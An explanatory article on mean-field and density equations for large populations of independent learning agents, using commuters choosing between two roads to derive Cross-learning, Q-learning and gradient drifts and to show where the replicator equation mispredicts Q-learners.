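# Mean-field equations for large populations of learning agents

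## What a population of independent learners is

A mean-field equation for learning agents is a single equation that describes how a very large group of agents changes as its members learn. An agent is anything that repeatedly picks one of several actions and adjusts its later picks to how the earlier ones turned out, such as a commuter, a program that trades stocks or a self-driving car. When thousands of agents learn at once, the outcome for each depends on what the rest are doing, so an exact description has to track all of them together. A mean-field equation instead tracks the proportion of agents that lean strongly towards one action, the proportion that are undecided, and how these proportions change over time. Physicists have long treated heat and drifting particles this way. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*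 (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) traces the method's use for Q-learning, a common learning rule, from populations in which every agent affects every other to agents on networks.

### Two roads to work

Suppose a town's commuters drive to work each morning by one of two roads. The old road through the centre takes 20 minutes when empty, plus three minutes for every 10% of all commuters who choose it, so it takes 50 minutes when everyone does. The ring road is longer but never jams, so it always takes 35 minutes.

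Each commuter is an agent, and the two roads are its actions. After acting, an agent receives a number called the reward. Here the reward is the negative of the travel time in minutes, so a 40-minute drive gives −40 and a shorter drive gives a higher reward. An agent's policy, written π, gives the probability that it chooses each action. A commuter who takes the old road with probability 0.7 and the ring road with probability 0.3 has the policy (0.7, 0.3).

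To improve its policy, a Q-learning agent keeps a Q-value for each action, a running estimate of the reward that action brings. After each drive, the commuter moves the Q-value of the road they took towards the new reward by a fraction α of the difference, where α is the learning rate. If α = 0.1 and the old road's Q-value is −30, a 40-minute drive on that road gives a reward of −40 and lowers its Q-value to −31. The ring road's Q-value doesn't change, because the commuter learnt nothing about that road.

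Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulate route choice with learners of this kind in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*. They note that at α = 1 only the latest drive counts, and at α = 0 the estimate never changes. For values in between, they take 1/α as the rough number of updates an agent needs to catch up when the true reward changes. At α = 0.1 that means ten updates, which actually close about 65% of the gap. Each update requires a drive on the same road, so an agent that seldom takes that road may need months to make ten.

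### Population games

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which one agent's reward depends on what others do. Commuting is an example of a population game, which Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, also introduces with drivers choosing a route. A population game has many agents. Each is small, meaning that its choice has almost no effect on the others, and they are anonymous, meaning that nobody's reward would change if two of them swapped places.

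Smallness is the property people most often assume without checking, though it is easy to quantify. If 100,000 people commute in the town above, one driver who switches to the old road lengthens everyone else's trip by about a fiftieth of a second. If 22 people commute, the same switch lengthens the others' trips by nearly a minute and a half. The roads and drivers are of the same kind in both cases, but the 22 drivers do not make a population game in any useful sense. Anonymity can fail too, for instance when some vehicles are lorries that slow the road more than cars do, or when an agent cares only about what its friends choose.

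With all three properties in place, the only thing an agent's reward can depend on, apart from its own action, is the share of the population choosing each action. These shares make up the population state, written o. If 70,000 of the 100,000 take the old road, then o = (0.7, 0.3), the old road takes 41 minutes, and every driver on it receives −41, whoever they are. The game starts afresh the next morning, and yesterday's traffic leaves no trace on the road, only in the drivers' estimates. (Games in which the environment itself carries over from one round to the next need extra machinery.)

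A choice can become more or less valuable as more agents make it. *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of each. In one game, agents pick between two kinds of computer, and a Mac gains value as more people own one. In another, the El Farol bar problem, an evening at the bar is worth 1 if fewer than 60% of the population turn up and −1 otherwise, while staying at home is worth 0.

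The town's one obvious resting point is for half the commuters to take each road. Both roads then take 35 minutes and no one can gain by switching, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The traditional approach is simply to predict that outcome. Sandholm objects that this assumes players fully understand the game and correctly forecast everyone else's behaviour, which is a strong assumption for 100,000 drivers. The alternative is to model how the drivers actually adjust, and see where that leads and how long it takes.

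### Learning from rewards alone

An independent learner adjusts its behavior based on its own rewards. It does not observe or model the other agents, which affect its learning only by changing the rewards it receives. For example, a commuter choosing between two roads is an independent learner if she relies on her own past travel times and ignores who else was driving. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly broader definition. Its learners may also have other information, such as the reward of the action they did not take, provided that every agent has the same information. A radio bulletin that gives all commuters the travel times on both roads would meet this condition.

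Independent learning is attractive because each agent learns values only for its own actions. Learning a value for every combination of everyone's actions would require a number of values that grows exponentially with the number of agents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten agents with five actions each, which have 9,765,625 combinations. An independent learner in the same setting stores five values.

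What an independent learner is trying to learn keeps changing, because the other agents are learning too. Suppose that at first only 20% of commuters use the old road, which then takes 26 minutes. Those who try it find it nine minutes quicker than the ring road, so their Q-values for it rise and they use it again, as do others. By the time 70% of the town is on the old road, the trip takes 41 minutes. A commuter whose estimate is still near −26 is now off by about 15 minutes, although the estimate was right when it was formed and the road itself has not changed. Reinforcement learning researchers call such an environment non-stationary. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the exact condition: an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem as long as the other agents hold their policies fixed, but not when they are learning too.

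*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters in practice. In its experiment, 22 drivers in a traffic simulator choose between two routes once per simulated day, with minus the travel time as reward. When a self-driving car that learns replaced a single human driver, every algorithm tested found the best route. With ten learning cars, only two of the algorithms did so in runs of 8,000 simulated days, and independent Q-learning was not one of them. One of the two was still an independent method, so independent learners can sometimes succeed despite a moving target. The experiment differs from a population game because, with only 22 drivers, each driver's choice noticeably affects the others, and the cars could observe how many earlier drivers had taken each route. It does isolate the cause,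 though, because the number of simultaneous learners changed while the road and the task stayed the same.

Independent learners change the rewards as they learn. Someone designing a learning algorithm would treat this as a defect to repair, but a model of the population has to describe it, so the rewards in the model must change as fast as the learners change them.

### What a learner stores

To follow a learner through time, one tracks the numbers that its learning rule keeps updating, which the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues calls the critical parameters. Settings that stay fixed from the start, such as the learning rate, are not critical parameters. The basic theory also requires these settings to be the same for every agent. Real commuters would not meet this requirement, so *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) studies two groups of travellers who learn at different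 rates.

Some learners store their policy directly. A Cross learner, named after the rule's inventor, raises the probability of the action it has just taken, and raises it more when the reward was larger. For the commuters, travel times must first be rescaled so that quicker drives give larger positive rewards. With two roads, the policy has only one parameter, the probability of taking the old road, because the two probabilities sum to one.

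A Q-learner stores Q-values and works out its policy from them each time it has to choose. Under the usual rule, Boltzmann exploration, the choice between two actions depends only on the gap between their Q-values and on a fixed setting called the inverse temperature, τ. At τ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and the larger τ is, the more strongly it favours the action with the higher Q-value. The 2022 paper by Hu and colleagues shows why it is a mistake to track the policy instead of the two Q-values, even though doing so would save a variable. An example with two commuters illustrates the problem.

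Two agents with the same policy can take the same action, get the same reward and still change their policies in opposite directions. Suppose Ada's Q-values are −30 for the old road and −35 for the ring road, and Ben's are −40 and −45. Both gaps are 5 minutes, so with τ = 0.2 both drivers take the old road with probability 0.73. One morning they both take it, and the drive lasts 35 minutes. That is slower than Ada's estimate and quicker than Ben's, so with α = 0.1 her Q-value for the old road falls to −30.5 and his rises to −39.5. Ada will now take the old road with probability 0.71 and Ben with probability 0.75.

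Their gaps became unequal because each of them updated only their estimate for the road they took. If both had also learnt that the ring road took 35 minutes that morning, their gaps would have stayed equal, at 4.5, and a model that tracked only policies would have been accurate. Ordinary Q-learning, however, updates only the action taken. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a model that tracked only policies predicted that the population would rush to one product, but it settled on the other in all 100 simulated runs.

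### From a histogram to a curve

The population state alone does not determine what happens next. Suppose two towns each have 100,000 commuters, and 70% of them take the old road this morning. In the first town, every commuter chooses it with probability 0.7. In the second, 70,000 always take it and 30,000 never do. Travel times are the same in both towns. But if the commuters are Cross learners, the second town will never change, because the rule leaves a probability of exactly 0 or 1 where it is, while the first can still change. A model therefore has to track how the parameters that determine agents' choices are distributed over the population.

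A histogram can show how the learners' probabilities are distributed. For example, 1,000 Cross learners might have probabilities of taking the old road that follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Hu and colleagues use this starting distribution for a different game in their 2020 paper. With bars of width 0.1, about 341 agents fall between 0.5 and 0.6, 136 between 0.6 and 0.7, 21 between 0.7 and 0.8, and one or two beyond that. The counts below 0.5 mirror these. Narrower bars show more detail, but chance then makes the outline ragged. A bar of width 0.01 near the middle should hold about 40 agents, but will often hold 34 or 46. With a million agents, the same bar holds about 40,000, usually to within one per cent. As the population grows and the bars narrow together, the outline settles into a smooth curve.

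That curve is the density, p(x,t), where x is the critical parameter and t is time. Its height is scaled so that the area under it between two values of x is the proportion of agents in that range. The bar with 341 agents, for example, has an area of 0.341 and a height of 3.41. A density can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Q-learners have two parameters, so the bars stand on a grid of squares and the density is a surface over a plane. The density does not show which agent is where, but this does not matter in a population game because the agents are anonymous.

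Two kinds of differential equation can describe the learning. The first, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), gives the rate at which a quantity changes when that quantity depends only on time. For example, a commuter's Q-value for a road moves on average toward the road's current travel time, and it moves faster when the gap is wider. Given a starting value, solving the equation shows how that Q-value changes over time. Following 1,000 Q-learners on two roads this way takes 2,000 equations, none of which can be solved separately because every commuter's choices affect everyone's travel time.

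A partial differential equation, or PDE, describes a quantity that depends on several variables, as p depends on both x and t. It relates the change over time at a fixed x to the change across x at a fixed time. In a histogram, the number of agents in a bar grows as agents move in from neighbouring bars and shrinks as agents move out. If agents just below 0.6 are moving up quickly while those just above it are barely moving, agents pile up at 0.6. The PDE describes the same process for infinitely thin bars. Given a starting curve, its solution is the whole curve at every later moment. The average of the agents' policies under that curve gives the population state, which sets the rewards. That average is the "mean field" to which each agent responds.

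*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) takes its names for the two viewpoints from fluid mechanics. The Lagrangian view follows each agent, and the Eulerian view describes how much of the population is at each fixed location.

### Two other things called "mean field"

The phrase has two other common uses, and a search will mostly find those. A mean-field game also has infinitely many anonymous players, but *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) describes them as perfectly rational optimisers, and the aim is to compute an equilibrium. Trial-and-error learning can be used to compute it. For example, *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2024) solves such games with a form of Q-learning. The course of learning then affects only the computing time, whereas for a population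 of independent learners it is the result being sought. Mean-field reinforcement learning, which dates from *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a method for training agents. Each agent learns how good its actions are against the average action of its neighbours, as if it faced a single opponent. It is not an independent learner, because it takes the others' behaviour as an input. The method produces trained policies, but no equation for how a population of them is distributed.

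## Deciding whether one equation per agent is too many

To model a learning population directly, write one equation for each agent and solve them all together. Number the agents from 1 to N. Let xᵢ be agent i's critical parameters and rᵢ the rewards that its actions would bring at that moment. The model is

dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ, rᵢ), for i = 1, 2, …, N,

where f is the average effect of the learning rule, the same for every agent. If each agent has d critical parameters, the model has N × d equations, so a thousand commuters with two Q-values each need 2,000.

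For the old road, let qᵢ be commuter i's Q-value and πᵢ the probability that they take that road. Each drive moves the Q-value a fraction α of the way towards the reward r, and the commuter makes such a drive with probability πᵢ. On average, then,

dqᵢ/dt = α πᵢ (r − qᵢ), where r = −(20 + 30 × the average of all N probabilities).

One could solve each commuter's two equations separately if the travel time, and therefore r, were constant. But r contains everyone's probabilities, and each probability depends on that commuter's Q-values. Suppose τ = 0.2 and everyone is undecided between the roads. If one of 100,000 commuters raises their Q-value for the old road by a minute, the drive on it gets longer by less than a thousandth of a second. If they all do, it gets longer by a minute and a half. A single commuter therefore has almost no effect on the others, but solving one commuter's equations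 requires knowing what the others are doing.

In 2020, Hu and colleagues wrote that this system becomes intractable as the population grows, because the rewards couple its equations. Hu, Leung and Leung (2019), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*, had pointed to the number of equations, which grows in proportion to the number of agents. Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026), in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, attribute the difficulty to the "curse of dimensionality", the very rapid growth in the work needed to cover a space as its dimensions increase. These are different objections, and "intractable" could mean that nobody can analyse the system, that nobody can write down its rewards, or that a computer would take too long to solve it.

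### Analysing the equations

Analysing a system means learning how it behaves without running it from every possible start. This usually involves finding its fixed points, the states in which nothing changes, and checking whether each is stable, meaning that the system returns to it after a small push. With one equation for one number, a sketch of the rate of change against that number is enough, because the fixed points are where the curve crosses zero. But the state of 1,000 two-action Q-learners has 2,000 dimensions, so finding a fixed point means solving 2,000 equations at once. The usual stability test starts from a table of how each of the 2,000 rates responds to each of the 2,000 parameters, which has four million entries.

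Cross learners show how many fixed points such a space can have. If an agent takes the old road with probability π, then π changes at an average rate of π(1 − π) times the difference between the two roads' rewards. This is zero if π is 0 or 1, so every arrangement in which no agent ever switches roads is a fixed point. For 1,000 agents there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such arrangements, a number with 302 digits. In a population game, only the number of agents on the old road matters, which leaves 1,001 distinct cases. A density treats arrangements with the same number on the old road as one, because it doesn't identify individual agents.

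A density also allows short statements about the whole population. The 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues uses one to show that the average probability among Cross learners changes at a rate equal to the difference in rewards times the average of π(1 − π). Since π(1 − π) is 0.25 for an undecided agent and 0.09 for an agent at 0.9, an undecided population shifts almost three times as fast as one in which every agent leans 90% one way or the other. Averaging the N individual equations gives the same result without a density, but the average of π(1 − π) itself changes as the agents learn, and following it takes the whole distribution.

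Individual equations can sometimes be analyzed even when N is large. For example, *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) and *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) use one Q-learning equation per player to study whether learning on networks converges. This is a narrower question than how the population changes over time.

### Writing down the rewards

A model also needs the reward for every situation an agent can face. In a general game, an agent's reward may depend on exactly who does what. With 20 agents and two actions, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so each agent needs a table with that many rewards, and every extra agent doubles the table's size. In an anonymous game, the reward depends only on the agent's own action and on how many of the other 19 agents take the old road. That count ranges from 0 to 19, so the table has only 2 × 20 = 40 entries.

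Kara and Başar (2025) give the general formula in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*. With n actions and N agents, anonymity reduces each agent's table from nᴺ entries to n × C(N + n − 2, n − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. In their example of five agents with three actions, the table shrinks from 243 entries to 45. *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games* (2008) describes games with such short tables as arguably the only many-player games that make computational sense.

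Anonymity alone does not keep the reward table small when there are many actions. For 1,000 agents with ten actions, the same formula still gives about 3 × 10²² entries. The commuters need no table because a simple rule gives the old road's travel time from the share of commuters on it, whatever the size of the town. The difficulty is real, but anonymity and a simple reward rule remove it without a density equation, and they help the N individual equations just as much.

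### Computing each step

A computer solves the equations in small time steps, and the work per step depends on how the agents interact. If each of 1,000 agents plays against every other agent, they form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. With 100,000 agents, there are about five billion pairs.

In other kinds of population, computing the interactions between pairs can be slow. *On reduced inertial PDE models for Cucker-Smale flocking dynamics* (2024) compares a simulated flock, whose members adjust their velocities to one another according to distance, with equations for the flock's density. The simulation's computing time grew faster than the number of members, while the density equations' time stayed constant and was already shorter at about 600 members. The timings in *Clustering in co-evolving opinion dynamics* (2026), where simulated people influence those near them in a social space,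 follow the same pattern.

Commuters are much easier to simulate than flocks. A flock simulation needs the distance between every two members, whereas every driver on the old road has the same travel time. Each step therefore only has to average the commuters' probabilities, calculate the travel time once, and update each commuter's Q-values, so the work grows in proportion to N. A laptop can simulate 100,000 commuters over 1,000 mornings in seconds or minutes.

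Pairwise play often reduces to counting how many agents chose each action. In the 2019 simulations by Hu and colleagues, 1,000 agents played two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma against random opponents, and each received its average payoff. When every agent plays every other, that average depends only on the count, so there is no need to compute all 499,500 games. Agents who met only 50 opponents per step behaved like those who met all 999. On a network, only neighbours play each other. The 1,000 agents that Wang and colleagues simulate have four neighbours each on average, which makes 2,000 pairs. The number of pairs is a reason to give up individual equations only when nearly every pair interacts in its own way, as in a flock.

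A single run also avoids the curse of dimensionality, because it follows one path through the 2,000-dimensional space and updates 2,000 numbers at each step. The problem would arise if one wanted to map the whole space.

### The size of the density

A computer has to store the density too, most simply as its value in each cell of a grid. For agents with two Q-values, a 200 by 200 grid has 40,000 cells, which is 20 times the 2,000 numbers needed to describe 1,000 agents individually. The two descriptions are the same size at 20,000 agents, and for 100,000 commuters the grid needs a fifth as many numbers. The comparison is rough because a cell and an agent do not need exactly the same arithmetic.

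| Learners | Parameters per agent | Numbers for 1,000 agents | Grid cells (points per axis) | Population at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, two actions | 1 | 1,000 | 200 (200) | 200 |
| Q-learning, two actions | 2 | 2,000 | 40,000 (200) | 20,000 |
| Q-learning, three actions | 3 | 3,000 | 125,000 (50) | about 42,000 |
| Q-learning, ten actions | 10 | 10,000 | about 10¹⁷ (50) | about 10¹⁶ |

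Each extra parameter multiplies the number of grid cells by the number of points per axis, which is the curse of dimensionality. Storing the ten-action grid at eight bytes per cell would take nearly 800 petabytes. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) similarly warns that representing the distribution in mean-field games becomes prohibitive when agents have many states and actions. In the opinion model, a density equation with just one dimension fewer ran about 100 times faster than the full one.

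Networks can make this worse, because an accurate density may have to cover pairs of neighbours. In the main test of Geng and colleagues, each agent has four Q-values, so a density over pairs has eight dimensions. A grid with 50 points per axis would have about 4 × 10¹³ cells. The simulation they compared with their theory had 100 agents, or 400 Q-values. Following sample points through the density avoids the grid, but it means solving an individual agent's equation for each point.

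Simulated agents pick their actions by chance, so runs differ, and the 2019 and 2020 papers both average 100 runs of 1,000 agents for each setting. A density equation has a small advantage because it needs to be solved only once per setting. But one run with 100,000 agents would take the same work as the 100 smaller runs and smooth out much of the same noise, so the advantage is smaller than it looks.

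The density's lasting advantage is that its size does not depend on N. In a long survey of games and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán identifies mean-field models as the only ones for which the amount of computation does not depend on N either. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the assumptions that the agents are interchangeable and so numerous that each has a negligible effect on the whole. A density equation is therefore a compact description that one can analyse, but solving it only sometimes takes less computation than solving one equation per agent.

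### Choosing a description

The number of agents is the first thing to check, though the thresholds are rough. Individual equations suit a handful of agents because they keep the agents distinct, and differences between agents can decide the outcome. In one case in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025), learners that take future rewards into account settle down if they start with the same policy but oscillate if they start with different ones.

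Simulating each agent is the right choice for populations between about 20 and several hundred. Kara and Başar describe a middle range with too few agents for a mean-field approximation and too many for learning methods that track every opponent separately. At this size, one agent's choice still noticeably shifts the others' rewards, as it did for the 22 drivers in the traffic experiment, and a simulation takes very little compute. *From interacting agents to density-based modeling with stochastic PDEs* (2019) points out that simulation remains valid at every population size, so it is the safe choice when in doubt.

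With about a thousand agents or more, the error from treating the population as infinite is often small, and the choice of method depends on the number of critical parameters. Solving a density equation on a grid is practical with one or two such parameters, and still possible with three or four if the grid is coarse. With more than four, it is better to simulate the agents or follow sample points.

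The question being studied can matter more than both numbers. Suppose it is about the role of chance when agents choose between Macs and Windows computers, and Macs become the better choice once a third of the population has one. If 1,000 agents each pick a Mac with probability one third, the number of Mac users in the first round will usually fall between about 300 and 360. Chance may then lead one population to settle on Macs and an identical one to settle on Windows. Repeated simulations show how often each happens, whereas a density equation without a noise term gives the same answer every time.

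A density equation can be worth writing to study how a whole distribution evolves, even when a laptop could simulate the population. Hu and colleagues (2020) solved one for a game in which defecting always earns a higher payoff than cooperating. Different starting distributions led to visibly different patterns of change, and the solution gave each pattern as a smooth curve, free of the noise of individual runs.

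## Finding the average rate at which one agent learns

The individual equations and the density equation both use the drift, the average rate at which an agent's parameters change, given their current values. A learning rule describes a single round, in which the agent picks an action at random, receives a reward and changes its parameters by a jump. To derive the drift from this rule, we average the jump and then let the jumps shrink.

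To find the average rate, we average over the actions the agent might take. Suppose a commuter takes the old road with probability 0.73 and has a Q-value of −30 for it, with α = 0.1. If the drive takes 41 minutes, the Q-value falls by 1.1 on mornings when the commuter takes that road and does not change on other mornings, so the average change is 0.73 × (−1.1) = −0.80. A population game needs no other averaging, because the population state determines the reward of each road. In a two-player game, we would also average over the opponent's possible actions.

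To shrink the jumps, replace each morning by 1/δ shorter rounds and make each update δ times as large. With ten rounds, the Q-value falls by about 0.11 whenever the commuter takes the old road, which happens about seven times in ten. The average change per morning is still about −0.80, but luck matters less. The typical deviation from the average is 0.49 minutes with one round, 0.15 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. As δ goes to zero only the average remains, and the Q-value follows a smooth curve whose slope is the drift:

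v(x) = lim E[x(t + δ) − x(t)] / δ as δ → 0,

where E stands for the average over the agent's random action.

The limit is an approximation because it assumes many trips to work in a morning, and a real driver makes only one. The approximation is good when α is so small that the parameters barely change in the time luck takes to even out. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* skips the limit and applies the average jump once per round, which is closer to how a simulation runs. At α = 0.01, this reproduced the average course of simulated Q-learners.

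In what follows there are two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂, and π is the probability of the first.

### Cross learning

A Cross learner that takes the first action moves π towards 1 by a fraction r₁ of the remaining distance. If it takes the second action, π moves towards 0 by a fraction r₂ of its current value. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1 for this to make sense. The average jump is

π × r₁(1 − π) − (1 − π) × r₂π,

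which simplifies to the drift

dπ/dt = π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₂).

For the commuters, let the reward be (50 − travel time)/30, with time in minutes. An empty old road then earns 1, a full one earns 0, and the ring road always earns 0.5. With 70% of the town on the old road, the drive takes 41 minutes and earns 0.3. A driver with π = 0.7 takes the old road on seven mornings in ten, and each time π rises by 0.09. On the other three mornings, π falls by 0.35. The average change is −0.042, which matches the formula. The driver becomes more likely to take the worse road after most mornings, but less likely to take it on average.

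The driver sees only one road's reward each morning, but the drift depends on both rewards because it averages over the driver's two possible choices. A Cross learner therefore needs to know only its own action and its own reward.

In their 2020 simulations, Hu and colleagues multiplied every update by a step size of 0.01, which let them use rewards outside the range from 0 to 1. A step size α multiplies the drift by α. It also makes the smooth approximation much more credible, because jumps of 0.09 and 0.35 are not small.

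This drift was already known from evolutionary game theory, where the replicator equation describes a population of competing types, each of which grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. With actions in place of types, the equation is dπⱼ/dt = πⱼ(rⱼ − r̄), where r̄ is the agent's average reward. For two actions, this is the Cross drift. Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning rule of this family converges to the replicator equation in the continuous-time limit, so the equation can describe individual learning as well as biological evolution. A working paper with the same title adds that this result requires certain conditions. When they fail, the replicator process still shapes the limit, but so does a second effect called probability matching.

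### Q-learning

A Q-learner turns its Q-values into a policy by the softmax formula, the usual name for Boltzmann exploration in machine learning:

π₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(Q₁ − Q₂))), π₂ = 1 − π₁.

Averaging the jump as in the 41-minute example gives the equation already used for the old road, now with one line for each action:

dQⱼ/dt = α πⱼ(Q)(rⱼ − Qⱼ), for j = 1, 2.

The notation πⱼ(Q) shows that the probability is computed from the current Q-values. Like a Cross learner, the agent needs to know only its own action and reward.

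The factor πⱼ appears because the agent updates only the action it took, so its estimate for a rarely chosen action changes slowly. Suppose a commuter with α = 0.1 takes the ring road on 5% of mornings and the old road on the rest. If both roads change, the estimate for the old road closes half its error in about seven mornings, while the estimate for the ring road takes about 139. Abdallah and Kaisers (2016) call this the policy bias in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*. They compared ordinary Q-learning with an imaginary learner that updates every action every time, on a task with two actions worth −1 and 1. The error was smallest when the agent chose both actions equally often and grew quickly as the agent favored one action more. Raising the learning rate did not remove the error.

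Papers in this field define τ differently, so anyone copying a formula should check which definition it uses. Hu and colleagues multiply the Q-values by τ, as this report does. The survey *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) divides them by τ, so a τ of 3 in one convention is a τ of 1/3 in the other. Confusing the two can turn a decisive agent into an indecisive one.

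### Gradient ascent

A gradient learner shifts its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward, πr₁ + (1 − π)r₂. The slope of that expression in π is r₁ − r₂, so

dπ/dt = α(r₁ − r₂), cut off at 0 and 1.

Because of the cut-off, the drift is zero when π is 1 and the first action is better, or when π is 0 and the first action is worse. The update does not depend on which action the agent took, so no averaging over actions is needed.

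The agent must know the rewards of both actions in every round, or be able to estimate the slope. Bloembergen and colleagues consider this generally infeasible in practice. However, a commuter who hears both travel times on the radio could do it.

Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, set the drifts of six algorithms side by side and found the same reward difference in all of them. Cross learning is gradient ascent with each action's update weighted by the probability of choosing it. (Their general formula for gradient ascent subtracts the plain average of all the rewards, which for two actions gives α(r₁ − r₂)/2. The same α then means half the speed.)

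The weighting matters most when π is near 0 or 1. At π = 0.02 and equal α, a gradient learner moves about 50 times as fast as a Cross learner. A Cross learner can never leave π = 0, but a gradient learner can if the first action becomes the better one. In a version of the El Farol bar game, Hu and colleagues (2020) cut the crowding threshold from 60% to 20% partway through and later raised it to 50%. The gradient learners adjusted sooner than the other two kinds, but some of their lead over the Cross learners must come from their larger step size (0.05 versus 0.01).

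### Tracking Q-learners by their policy alone

The example of Ada and Ben, the two commuters with equal policies, showed that π does not determine how a Q-learner will change. Tracking π alone is still tempting because a commuter affects the traffic only through π, and the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues listed the policy as one possible critical parameter for Q-learning.

The best-known model of Q-learning makes this choice. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived it for a slight variant of the learning rule, and Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, for Q-learning. For any number of actions it reads

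dπⱼ/dt = ατ πⱼ (rⱼ − Σₖ πₖrₖ) + α πⱼ Σₖ πₖ ln(πₖ/πⱼ),

and for two actions it shortens to

dπ/dt = α π(1 − π) [τ(r₁ − r₂) − ln(π/(1 − π))].

The reward term is the replicator equation again. The logarithmic term pulls the agent back towards choosing all actions equally often, and the pull strengthens as the policy becomes more one-sided. Biologists would call these terms selection and mutation, which explains the title of the 2003 paper.

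The derivation shows where the trouble enters. Under softmax, ln(π/(1 − π)) equals τ(Q₁ − Q₂). Differentiating gives

dπ/dt = τ π(1 − π)(dQ₁/dt − dQ₂/dt),

which is correct for any Q-learner. Now suppose that both Q-values move at the rate α(rⱼ − Qⱼ), without the factor πⱼ. The difference in brackets becomes α(r₁ − r₂) − α(Q₁ − Q₂). Only the gap between the Q-values appears in it, and the gap is ln(π/(1 − π))/τ. The Q-values drop out and the two-action equation above is what remains.

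With the true drift, the bracket is α[π(r₁ − Q₁) − (1 − π)(r₂ − Q₂)]. Q₁ and Q₂ carry different weights, so the gap between them no longer determines the result, and the Q-values cannot be eliminated from the formula. The replicator equation thus contains two simplifications, which Hu and colleagues separated in their 2022 paper. It assumes that agents update every Q-value in every round, and it treats two agents with equal policies as identical even if their Q-values differ. The algebra shows that the second simplification introduces no error as long as the first holds.

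This also gives a test for any set of critical parameters. If the right-hand side of the drift equation contains anything besides those parameters, the rewards and the fixed settings, the set is too small.

Ada and Ben also show the size of the error. Her Q-values start at −30 and −35, his at −40 and −45. Let both roads take 35 minutes every morning from now on, with α = 0.1 and τ = 0.2. Solving the equations gives these probabilities of taking the old road:

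| Morning | Ada (Q-learning drift) | Ben (Q-learning drift) | Either (replicator equation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Ada is too optimistic about the old road, so she takes it often and soon learns that it is slower than she thought. Ben is too pessimistic about both roads. He mostly drives on the old one, so his estimate of that road recovers first, and for about a week it looks better and better to him even though the two roads are equally fast. The replicator equation is wrong about both drivers, and its error is larger for Ben.

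All of these curves end at 0.5. Setting either drift to zero gives Qⱼ = rⱼ, so the two models have the same resting points. If there is only one resting point and the agents reach it, the replicator equation predicts the correct endpoint but the wrong path to it. If there are several, it can also predict the wrong endpoint.

### The test with a thousand agents

Hu and colleagues (2022) compared both models with simulations, averaging 100 runs of 1,000 Q-learners for each setting. In one test, identical agents played a public goods game, in which defecting always earns a higher reward than cooperating. They started with both Q-values at 4, well above any reward possible in the game. The replicator equation's predicted speed of learning was visibly wrong, and differences between agents can't explain the error because the agents were identical.

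The replicator equation failed more dramatically in a product-choice game whose rules change. It predicted that the agents would end up choosing Macs, but every run ended at Windows. A Mac is worth 0.5 plus the share of Mac users. For the first ten time steps, a Windows computer is worth 1 minus 1.5 times that share, so Macs are the better choice once they have 20% of the population. After that Windows improves, and Macs are better only once they have half. The agents started with varied Q-values, averaging −0.5 for Mac and 0 for Windows, with τ = 3 and α = 0.1. The density equation that Hu and colleagues built from the Q-learning drift followed the simulations.

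A rough calculation shows how the replicator equation goes wrong. About 23% of the agents pick a Mac at the start, so a Mac is worth 0.73 and a Windows computer 0.66. A typical agent has Q-values of −0.5 for Mac and 0 for Windows, and picks a Mac 18% of the time. If it updated both estimates in every round, its Mac estimate would rise by 0.12 per step and its Windows estimate by 0.07, so more than half the population would be picking Macs before the rules changed. But the agent seldom tries a Mac, so its Mac estimate rises by only 0.02 per step while its Windows estimate rises by 0.05. The share of Macs therefore falls even though Macs are the better product.

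The comparison is slightly unfair to the replicator equation because Hu and colleagues apply it to a varied population by replacing the individual probability with the population share, which also discards the spread of policies. They mention using one equation for each starting policy but reject this as intractable. Still, the calculation above needs only a single typical agent, so the missing factor πⱼ is enough to reverse the direction of learning.

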